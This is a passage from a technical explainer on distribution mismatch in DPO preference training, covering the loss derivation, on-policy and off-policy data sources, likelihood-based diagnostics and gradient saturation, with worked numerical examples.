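# Distribution mismatch between teacher responses and a model's own outputs in preference optimisation

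## Preference optimisation and where its training responses come from

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Developers usually apply it late in training a chat model, once the model can follow instructions. The responses can come from the model being trained (the *target model*), from people or from another model. In many datasets the better response comes from a stronger model, the *teacher*. A teacher has its own style of wording, layout and reasoning, and the target model may give such text a very low probability. The distribution mismatch is this gap between the responses in the data and those the target model would produce, and it can weaken or even spoil the training.

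### Responses as probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these, in the notation that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

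$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and generating a response means sampling from it. Papers often call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is usually tiny. A 200-token response in which each token has probability one half has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. People therefore work with logarithms, which add up over the tokens. The log-probability of this response is about −139, and it would be about −277 if each token had probability one quarter. Modest differences per token add up to large differences between whole responses, which matters a lot when the model being trained didn't write the response.

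The simplest way to train on responses is supervised fine-tuning. The training set pairs each prompt $x$ with one good response $y$, and the loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. Minimising this loss raises the probability of every token in the response, whoever wrote it. Zeng and colleagues point out that this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the writer's distribution to the model's. The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

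Supervised fine-tuning uses only good examples, whereas a preference pair also includes a bad one. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a *chosen* response $y_w$ and a *rejected* response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The label for which response is better can come from a person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to give a response a numerical score.

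### Bradley-Terry and the KL-regularised objective

To train on comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

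Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95%. The logistic curve $\sigma$ follows from assuming that a judge perceives each reward with independent, Gumbel-distributed noise and picks whichever response looks better at that moment.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The derivation below depends on this. The model also requires preferences to be transitive on average, but those of real groups of annotators may not be. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people, each consistent, who rank three answers as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability two thirds, and no set of scores can reproduce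 this cycle.

Given a reward, what should the model maximise? Reward alone would be risky, because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and a model optimised without restraint can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges the model for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

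Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the target model taken before preference training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises departures from it. The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then maximises this objective by reinforcement learning. The second step must keep sampling new responses from the target model, because the objective averages over $y\sim\pi$, the model's own output.

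### From the objective to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got there by solving the objective on paper. Write the KL term out as an average and collect terms. For a single prompt the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

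where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. The term with $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

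Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The two responses share a prompt, so they share $Z(x)$, and it cancels in the difference. What remains is a probability for each comparison, written in terms of models alone. Replace $\pi^*$ by the trainable target model $\pi_\theta$, and that probability depends on a single number for each pair, the *margin*:

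$$m=\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the target model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response. The chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(m)$. Maximising the likelihood of the labels therefore means minimising the DPO loss, an average over all the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal D$:

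$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

The *implicit reward* of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −140 to the chosen response and −150 to the rejected one. Before the first update, the target model assigns the same values, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training changes the target model's values to −135 and −155, the implicit rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The loss for each pair uses four log-probabilities, two from each model, and computing them doesn't require generating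 text.

The KL-regularised objective averages over responses that the target model produces, whereas the DPO loss averages over a fixed dataset of preference pairs. The two have the same solution under ideal conditions, including enough comparisons across all the responses that matter. With limited data, as Zeng and colleagues note, DPO has a larger set of solutions than RLHF, and some of them put probability on responses that appear in none of the pairs.

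### The gradient and its two factors

The gradient shows what a training step does. Since the reference model is frozen, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{difference of log-likelihood gradients}}\Big]$$

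(Anyone checking this against the paper should use its main text; the appendix prints the derivation with the signs swapped inside $\sigma$.)

The difference of log-likelihood gradients sets the direction of the update, which is the supervised fine-tuning step for the chosen response minus the same step for the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales each pair's update. It starts at exactly 0.5 for every pair because every margin is zero. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, and it rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way and the margin becomes negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one without this weight could make the model degenerate. In summarisation, the model repeated a single word.

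The weight does not depend on how probable the two responses were initially. A pair that the target model might have written itself and a pair from a very different model both start at 0.5. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *WPO* that the pair the model is more likely to produce should count for more.

The main settings vary between projects. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Zhou and colleagues used 0.01. With a smaller $\beta$, the log-probabilities have to move further before the margin reaches a given size and the weight approaches zero.

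### On-policy and off-policy, offline and online

A response is *on-policy* if the target model produced it, in its current or a recent state. Every other response is *off-policy*, whether it comes from a teacher, a person or a much older checkpoint (a saved earlier state) of the same model. The terms are relative to the target model, so a response sampled from Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat is on-policy for training that model and off-policy for training any other.

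*Offline* and *online* are about timing. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, complete before training begins. Online training samples new responses as it goes.

Writers often conflate the on-policy/off-policy distinction with the online/offline one. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, define the on-policy setting as one in which the model samples outputs during training, which also describes online training. The original DPO recipe is offline but starts on-policy. It samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, collects human labels and then trains on the resulting fixed dataset. At the first update the target and reference models are identical, so every response in the dataset is on-policy. The target model then changes as it trains, and by the end of a long run it may rarely produce those responses.

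| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | The target model's own samples, collected once. On-policy at the first update, less so as training goes on. | New samples from the current target model at each step or round. |
| **Off-policy** | A published set of responses from other models. | New teacher responses, collected while training runs. |

Rafailov and colleagues already saw a difficulty with reusing public preference datasets. Their derivation suits pairs sampled from the reference model, but the model that generated a public dataset is often unavailable. As a stopgap, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the data and the model.

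### Ways to fill a pair

In the early open-source recipes, neither response in a preference pair came from the target model. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the dataset that set this pattern, used 63,967 instructions and a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small ones such as Alpaca-7B. Four models drawn at random answered each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pool included weak and strong models from the same families so that writing style would not correlate with quality.

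Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned these scores into pairs. They took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, reasoning that a random choice would give more variety and a harder task than always taking the worst. They then used DPO to train a model built on Mistral 7B, with no samples from that model in the preference data. Although Zephyr itself is now outdated, its way of making data is still in use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still has a large model score responses on the same four qualities, and adds a method for selecting which responses to compare. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a public collection of 272,898 pairs, drawn partly from UltraFeedback, that mixes on-policy and off-policy responses.

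A cheaper variant skips the scoring and always treats the response from the model known to be stronger as the chosen one. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) did this with GPT-4 as the stronger model and the older InstructGPT as the weaker one. Intel's widely used orca_dpo_pairs, which has 12,859 pairs, takes the same approach. According to the data company Argilla, the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is simply assumed to be the better one. Hugging Face's *Intel Neural-Chat 7b* (2023) reports that the rejected responses came from Llama-2-13b-chat.

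This set compares a teacher's answers with the model's own only if the model being trained is Llama-2-13b-chat. Intel used the set to train *neural-chat-7b-v3-1*, whose model card lists Mistral-7B as the base, so both responses in every pair were off-policy.

Assuming that the stronger model's response is always better also produces noisy labels. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, took one response each from Gemma-2-9B-IT and the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct for a large set of prompts and used a reward model to pick the better one. Gemma's response won only about 70% of the time. Always choosing Gemma's response halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses, compared with using the reward model's choices.

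A *hybrid pair* has a chosen response from a teacher and a rejected response from the target model. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2024) built such pairs in *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion*. Ten open models of 9 to 236 billion parameters each gave several responses to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response came from the target, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a similar method used in production for the Chinese TeleChat models. Responses came from a pool of models. The chosen response was always among the highest-scoring, and the rejected one had to come from a TeleChat model. The two scores also had to differ by at least 2, and the final set contained 98,273 pairs.

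Zhou and colleagues call a whole dataset "hybrid". For each prompt, they pool five samples from the target model with one from GPT-4-turbo, score them, and draw the pair from that pool. Some of the pairs are therefore hybrid in the sense above, and others consist of two of the model's own responses.

Lastly, both responses can come from the target model. Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) sampled two responses for each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a small model called PairRM. That study also relabelled the original UltraFeedback pairs with PairRM, so the same model judged both datasets. Many comparisons don't do this, so a difference they find between on-policy and off-policy data may come from a difference between judges.

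The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese models trained with the open model gpt-oss-120b as a teacher. The teacher wrote most of the responses for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from each target model and used gpt-oss-120b only to score them.

### Why teacher responses attract

The most obvious reason to train on a teacher's responses is that they can be better than the target model's own. If the target model gets a hard mathematics problem wrong in every sample, no ranking of those samples will yield a correct chosen response, but a teacher may supply one. Yang and colleagues sought this benefit when they tried to transfer the strengths of ten models to a single small one.

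Cost is another reason to use teacher responses. They are not free, but they are much cheaper than human annotation, and Cui and colleagues add that feedback from a model improves as the models improve. Compared with the target model's own samples, teacher responses save money mostly because they can be reused. One team can pay for a set of responses from other models, and everyone else can use it to train different target models. Tunstall and colleagues needed only two to four hours on 16 A100 processors for a typical run, because the data already existed. A model's own samples have to be generated and scored again for every new model. For example, the LLM-jp-4 developers built separate DPO datasets for their 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models.

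Preference pairs are also technically convenient because they need only text from the teacher. Older methods of transferring knowledge between models match the teacher's token probabilities, which requires access to those probabilities and reconciling two different vocabularies. Yang and colleagues point out that with preference pairs, even a proprietary model can be the teacher. However, the text doesn't include probabilities, and the same responses may be likely under one target model and very unlikely under another, so checking requires running the target model on them.

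## Measuring how far a teacher's responses are from the model

Checking how likely a teacher's response is under the target model takes one forward pass, in which the model reads the prompt and the finished response and gives each response token a probability. The most useful summary of these probabilities is the *mean token log-likelihood*, which Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, write as

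$$\bar\ell_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Some papers report the same quantity with the sign flipped and call it *surprisal*. Others report *perplexity*, which is $e^{-\bar\ell}$. A perplexity of 3 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

### Totals and means

Consider three responses, scored under the same target model:

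| Response | Tokens | Mean log-likelihood | Total log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, short | 100 | −0.4 | −40 | 1.5 |
| Teacher | 100 | −1.2 | −120 | 3.3 |
| Own, long | 300 | −0.4 | −120 | 1.5 |

The teacher's response and the model's own long response have about the same total probability, $8\times10^{-53}$. But the target model routinely writes text like the long response, whose total is low only because it has more tokens. The per-token means differ by a factor of three, so they distinguish the teacher's response, which is unusual for the model, from the long one. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also divides a related log-probability score by response length, to make responses of different lengths comparable.

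The totals are also worth recording, because the DPO loss uses them. Here the teacher response's total is 80 lower than that of the model's own response of the same length.

### The model's own samples as a baseline

A developer can learn little from a mean of −1.2 alone, because some tasks are less predictable than others. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that GPT-4's answers had a perplexity of 2.20 on grade-school mathematics and 6.15 on commonsense questions under the same Mistral model. The developer therefore has to compare the teacher's mean with a baseline, the mean for the target model's own samples on the same prompts. In the example above, the gap between the teacher's response and the baseline is 0.8 per token.

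For a fair comparison, the score should cover only the response tokens, with the prompt in the same chat format as in training. The baseline samples should come from the unmodified distribution (temperature 1, no truncation), since lower temperatures favour likely tokens and make the model's own text look more probable than it normally is. Means per token are not strictly comparable between target models with different vocabularies, because a model that splits text into fewer, longer tokens has to predict more text at each step.

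*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the average surprisal of different teachers' long mathematical solutions under the base model Qwen-2.5-7B. It was 0.55 for Magistral-Small, 0.65 for Qwen-3-8B, 0.83 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.36 for GPT-OSS-20B. Teacher size was a poor predictor of surprisal here. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, but its solutions were much closer to Qwen-2.5-7B than those of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

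In their work on weighted-reward preference optimisation (WRPO), Yang, Wan and colleagues plotted two histograms of average log-probability under LLaMA3-8B-Instruct for their hybrid pairs, one for the winning responses from the ten teachers and one for the model's own responses. The two histograms differed markedly. After DPO on the pairs, the log-probability of the winning responses had risen only marginally relative to that of the model's own.

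The histogram of winners combines responses from ten teachers, so it can't show how far any one teacher's responses are from the target model. Mistral-Large supplied 28% of the winners, while LLaMA3-70B, which is from the target model's own family, supplied only 10%. A developer choosing between teachers should draw a separate histogram for each.

Some evidence suggests that the measurement predicts training problems. Tiwari and colleagues computed the mean log-likelihood of the chosen responses under five target models before training, and DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the models where this likelihood was lowest. The models come from several families, so differences in vocabulary may account for part of the ranking. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in production. Its developers first used human-written refusals of unsafe requests as chosen responses.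 These had high perplexity under the target model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on refusals that the model wrote when prompted by a system message had neither effect.

A model's scores vary even on its own samples, so an average over a few prompts is unreliable. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) uses a variant of perplexity to rank ways of generating training answers. Rankings from 10 prompts were unstable, and using 50 to 100 gave better results.

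### Why a fixed probability threshold fails

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, define a response as on-policy if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)>\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. (Their prompts also include an image.) They use the reference model because, in their view, fine-tuning doesn't change a model's sampling probabilities much.

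The three responses in the table show that this definition fails. Setting $\epsilon$ to $10^{-20}$ admits the model's short response, which has a probability of $4\times10^{-18}$, and excludes the teacher's response. But it also excludes the model's long response, which is clearly on-policy. Any $\epsilon$ low enough to admit that response also admits the teacher's. A five-token reply with an average log-probability of −3 per token has a probability of $3\times10^{-7}$ and passes easily, although its tokens are far less typical of the model than the teacher's are.

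The definition is meant to support an argument about the KL penalty. If the trained model gives a response positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the KL divergence goes to infinity. Yang, Luo and colleagues conclude that a model trained with the KL-regularised objective can never learn such a response. This is true if the reference probability is exactly zero, but a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the penalty is finite and its size is what matters. Suppose the teacher assigns its own 100-token responses a total log-probability of −40 on average, and the reference model assigns them −120. A model that matched the teacher's distribution would then have a KL divergence of 80 from the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, that is a steep penalty of 8 units of reward.

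A better threshold is relative to the model's own samples. One option is to compare the teacher response's mean token log-likelihood under the target model with those of the model's own samples on the same prompt, and to treat the response as close if it scores above, say, the lowest 5% of them. The cut-off is arbitrary, but this test doesn't penalise long responses, and it adapts to prompts on which the model is uncertain. A teacher response that passes is still off-policy, because the target model didn't generate it.

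### Distance from the model and distance within the pair

Besides each response's distance from the target model, a preference pair has a distance between its chosen and rejected responses. The two distances can vary separately.

| Source of the pair | Distance from the model | Distance between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the target model | Small | Usually small |
| Two samples from one teacher | Often large | Usually small |
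| Two different teachers | Often large | Often large |
| Hybrid pair | Often large for the chosen response, small for the rejected one | Often large |

The difference between the log-likelihoods of two responses in a pair doesn't measure how different the responses are from each other. The target model may assign an average log-likelihood of −1.2 both to responses from a teacher that writes bulleted lists and to responses from one that writes terse prose. The difference is then zero, even though the two styles are easy to tell apart.

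Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show why this distance matters for training. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and assume that the two members of a pair are independent draws. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

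This result doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to hold. In it, $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ takes the place of the reward in the previous section's optimal model. DPO therefore rewards a response for being more probable under the distribution of chosen responses than under the distribution of rejected ones, whatever criterion produced the labels.

In a set of hybrid pairs, $\pi_w$ is the teacher's distribution, or a selection from it, and $\pi_l$ is the target model's. With the totals above, −40 under the teacher and −120 under the target model, the teacher's response gets a reward of 80 because it came from the teacher, even if the two answers are equally good. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of only 3 corresponds to a 95% preference. The formula describes an ideal optimum that real training on limited data won't reach, but it shows which direction the data push the model.

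### Training a classifier to tell chosen from rejected

A classifier can estimate this ratio from text alone. Suppose we train it on equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, and it learns the correct probability $c$ that a response was chosen. Then $c=\pi_w/(\pi_w+\pi_l)$, so $\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$, which is the reward that DPO ends up using.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran such a test with a linear classifier, labelling chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the target model the rejected ones, the scores piled up at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. When the target model wrote both and a reward model ranked them, the scores overlapped much more. The test costs little, and a developer can run it before any training:

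1. Split the data by prompt, so that both responses to a prompt land in the same half.
2. Turn each response into features, such as word counts or an embedding (a vector that a language model computes from the text).
3. Fit a logistic regression on one half, and measure its accuracy and loss on the other.
4. Repeat with pairs sampled entirely from the target model, as a baseline.

Chance performance is 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.693. A result near chance may mean the differences are subtle or the labels are mostly noise. Near-perfect accuracy needs a closer look. A logistic regression on word counts can't check a proof, so if it separates correct from incorrect proofs almost perfectly, it is probably using some surface cue.

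With hybrid pairs, the most likely cue is authorship. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neural classifiers could tell which of five chat models had written a response with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Within one model family, accuracy was 59.8% across all the models and at most 85.5% for any pair. Responses from a teacher in the target model's own family should therefore be harder, but not impossible, to tell apart from the target model's.

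If a judge chose the winners and the teacher sometimes lost, you can also train the classifier to predict the author instead of the label, then test how well its scores predict the label. If they predict it nearly as well as the original classifier's scores do, most of what is easy to learn from the pairs is who wrote each response. This check can't separate quality from authorship when the teacher's response is always the chosen one, because predicting the author and predicting the label are then the same task.

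Some cues are easy to remove, such as the stray speaker labels and markers for empty input that Wang and colleagues found in their target models' responses. Length is another obvious cue, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes dropping safety pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. But removing such cues may not be enough. Wang and colleagues evened out length, formatting and relevance one at a time in pairs with human-chosen responses, and none of these changes made the trained model substantially safer.

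### What likelihood leaves out

A high likelihood doesn't guarantee that a response resembles the model's own. Ren, Chen and Liu scored different styles of answer under Mistral-7B. On a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.5, against 6.3 for GPT-4o's direct answers, although the model was unlikely to write redundantly itself. Repetitive text is easy to predict once it has begun. In terms of distributions, let $T$ be the teacher and $\pi$ the target model. The average gap in total log-probability between the model's own samples and the teacher's is

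$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\pi)+H(T)-H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. A teacher with very uniform output has a low $H(T)$, which can hide a large KL divergence.

Ren, Chen and Liu's remedy is *self-aligned perplexity*. They put the target model's answer to a different question into the prompt as an example of style, tell the model to follow that style, and then score the teacher's response. The model then assigns a lower probability to text in a different style. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary perplexity was lower for Claude's direct answers than for step-by-step ones (1.96 against 2.09), but self-aligned perplexity was higher (2.45 against 2.26). Training on the step-by-step answers also produced the better model.

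A low likelihood is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the teacher phrases things differently, knows something the target model doesn't, or is wrong. Looking at individual tokens helps a bit. The teacher's total of −120 could come from 100 tokens at −1.2 each, which would suggest a difference in style throughout. It could also come from 90 tokens at −0.4 each and ten at −8.4 each, a probability of about 1 in 4,400 for each of the ten. Those ten might be facts, errors or just unusual words.

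*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers the entropy of the model's prediction at each token as well as the token's probability. If an improbable token comes where entropy is high, the model spread its probability over many candidates. If entropy is low, the model strongly favoured a different token. Teacher-written training data contained a prominent cluster of these improbable, low-entropy tokens, which the model's own samples lacked. Yang, Lai and colleagues instead use a token's *rank*, its place when all possible tokens are sorted from most to least probable. In their simulation, text from a less common pattern that the model had already learned and text from an unfamiliar distribution had similar average token probabilities (0.10 and 0.08) but clearly different average ranks (4.3 and 11.6).

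Entropy and rank don't show whether the teacher or the target model is right. In a confident conflict, the teacher may be making a mistake or supplying the correction that the target model most needs, and it takes a reference answer, a test or a judge to tell which. Text that the target model finds unlikely isn't generally worse, either. In the WRPO training data, the best teacher responses had an average reward-model score of 0.180, compared with 0.152 for the target model's best responses. Even the teachers' rejected responses averaged 0.158.

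## Why the loss can be satisfied before the model learns the teacher's answer

In a hybrid pair made from the 100-token responses in the examples above, the chosen response comes from the teacher and has a log-probability of −120 under the target model. The rejected response is the model's own and has a log-probability of −40. Before training, the model is therefore $e^{80}$ times more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one. DPO can cut its loss on this pair by more than 80% and still leave the teacher's response so unlikely that the model will almost never write it.

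### The first update

Every margin starts at zero, so this pair starts with a weight of 0.5, like any other. The weight would be the same even if the teacher's response had started with a log-probability of −1,200.

The distance from the model matters instead through the gradients of the log-likelihood. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to its logit is $1-p$. This is 0.33 for a token with a log-probability of −0.4 (the average in the model's own response), 0.70 for one at −1.2 (the teacher's average), and almost exactly 1 for one at −8.4. Raising the logit by 2 adds 0.34 to a log-probability of −0.4, 0.93 to one of −1.2, and 2.0 to one of −8.4.

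So an unlikely response gains log-probability quickly. These figures make the simplifying assumption that each logit changes independently. In a real network, tokens share parameters and a teacher's habits of wording recur across thousands of responses, so one update can raise the probability of many teacher responses at once. That probably makes the early rise even faster.

### How the margin grows and the weight fades

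Suppose that after some updates the log-probability of the teacher's response has risen from −120 to −100, while that of the rejected response is still −40. The margin is now $0.1\times 20=2$, so the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 and the loss from 0.693 to 0.127. But the teacher's response is still $e^{60}$ (about $10^{26}$) times less likely than the model's own.

In the version of the teacher's response with 90 tokens at a log-probability of −0.4 and ten at −8.4, the total rises by the required 20 if each of the ten unlikely tokens gains 2. Each of those tokens' probability then rises from about 1 in 4,400 to about 1 in 600. If they carry the facts or the reasoning step that made the teacher's answer better, the model still almost never produces them, even though the pair has already lost three quarters of its weight.

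Longer responses make this problem worse because the DPO loss uses total log-probabilities. The same rise of 20 is 0.2 per token in a 100-token response but 0.02 per token in a 1,000-token one. A teacher's long chain of reasoning can therefore saturate the gradient weight even when its mean token log-likelihood has changed too little to notice on a plot.

The margin can also grow when only the rejected response's log-probability changes. If it falls from −40 to −60 while the teacher response's stays at −120, the margin is again 2. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that strongly suppressing the rejected response stops learning on both responses, because the same weight scales both gradients. A falling loss on hybrid pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning from the teacher. Logging the two log-probabilities separately would show whether the teacher response is becoming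 more likely.

A weight of 0.12 isn't zero, of course, and training continues. How much does it slow down? Let $u$ be the rise in the chosen response's log-probability, and suppose that the rejected response stays put, that the log-likelihood gradient keeps a constant size and that the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Then for some constant $k$,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=k\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{e^{m}+m-1}{k\,\beta^{2}},\qquad m=\beta u$$

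At $\beta=0.1$, the numerator is 8.4 when the teacher's response reaches −100 and 2,988 when it reaches −40, where the model's own response started. Closing the whole gap therefore takes about 356 times as long as closing the first quarter of it, whereas with a constant weight it would take four times as long.

Most developers train with a variant of the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This partly makes up for the smaller weights if every pair saturates at about the same time, but not for a pair that saturates before the others in its batch. In a dataset that mixes hybrid pairs with pairs of the model's own responses, the pairs whose margins grow fastest lose their influence first, and those may well be the ones with a teacher response.

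### What β changes

The fading depends heavily on $\beta$, because $\beta$ converts log-probability into margin. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how far the loss on a pair must fall before the model assigns the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one, which is 80 here. When the model being trained gives the two responses equal probability, the margin is $\beta c$, so the ranking is correct if and only if the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

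For the running example, with the rejected response still at −40:

| β | Margin when the teacher's response reaches −100 | Weight at that point | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Time to reach −40, relative to time to reach −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.00005 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 356 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

All three values of $\beta$ come from published work. At 0.5, the loss on a pair is nearly satisfied almost as soon as the responses' log-probabilities start to change. At 0.01, the pair's gradient weight barely changes, so saturation isn't much of an obstacle. A claim that DPO can or can't learn from unlikely responses therefore doesn't mean much unless it specifies $\beta$.

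*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to understand the large-$\beta$ case. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. As $\beta$ grows, the loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0,\ \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta_\theta)$, which is a standard ranking loss with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as its target. Ranking losses ordinarily have a target of zero or more, so the chosen response must be at least as likely as the rejected one. Here the target is −80, and the model meets it as long as $\delta$ is no lower than it was before training.

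The gradient contains a factor of $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ slows the start of training under plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate. The first rise of 20 takes five times as many steps at 0.01 as at 0.1, though the full rise of 80 still takes only about one fifteenth as many. A low $\beta$ also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference on all responses, not just the teacher's.

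### Where training would ideally stop

The weight affects how fast the model moves. Where it should end up is a separate matter, and the KL-regularised objective has a definite answer, which follows from the formula for the optimal model:

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

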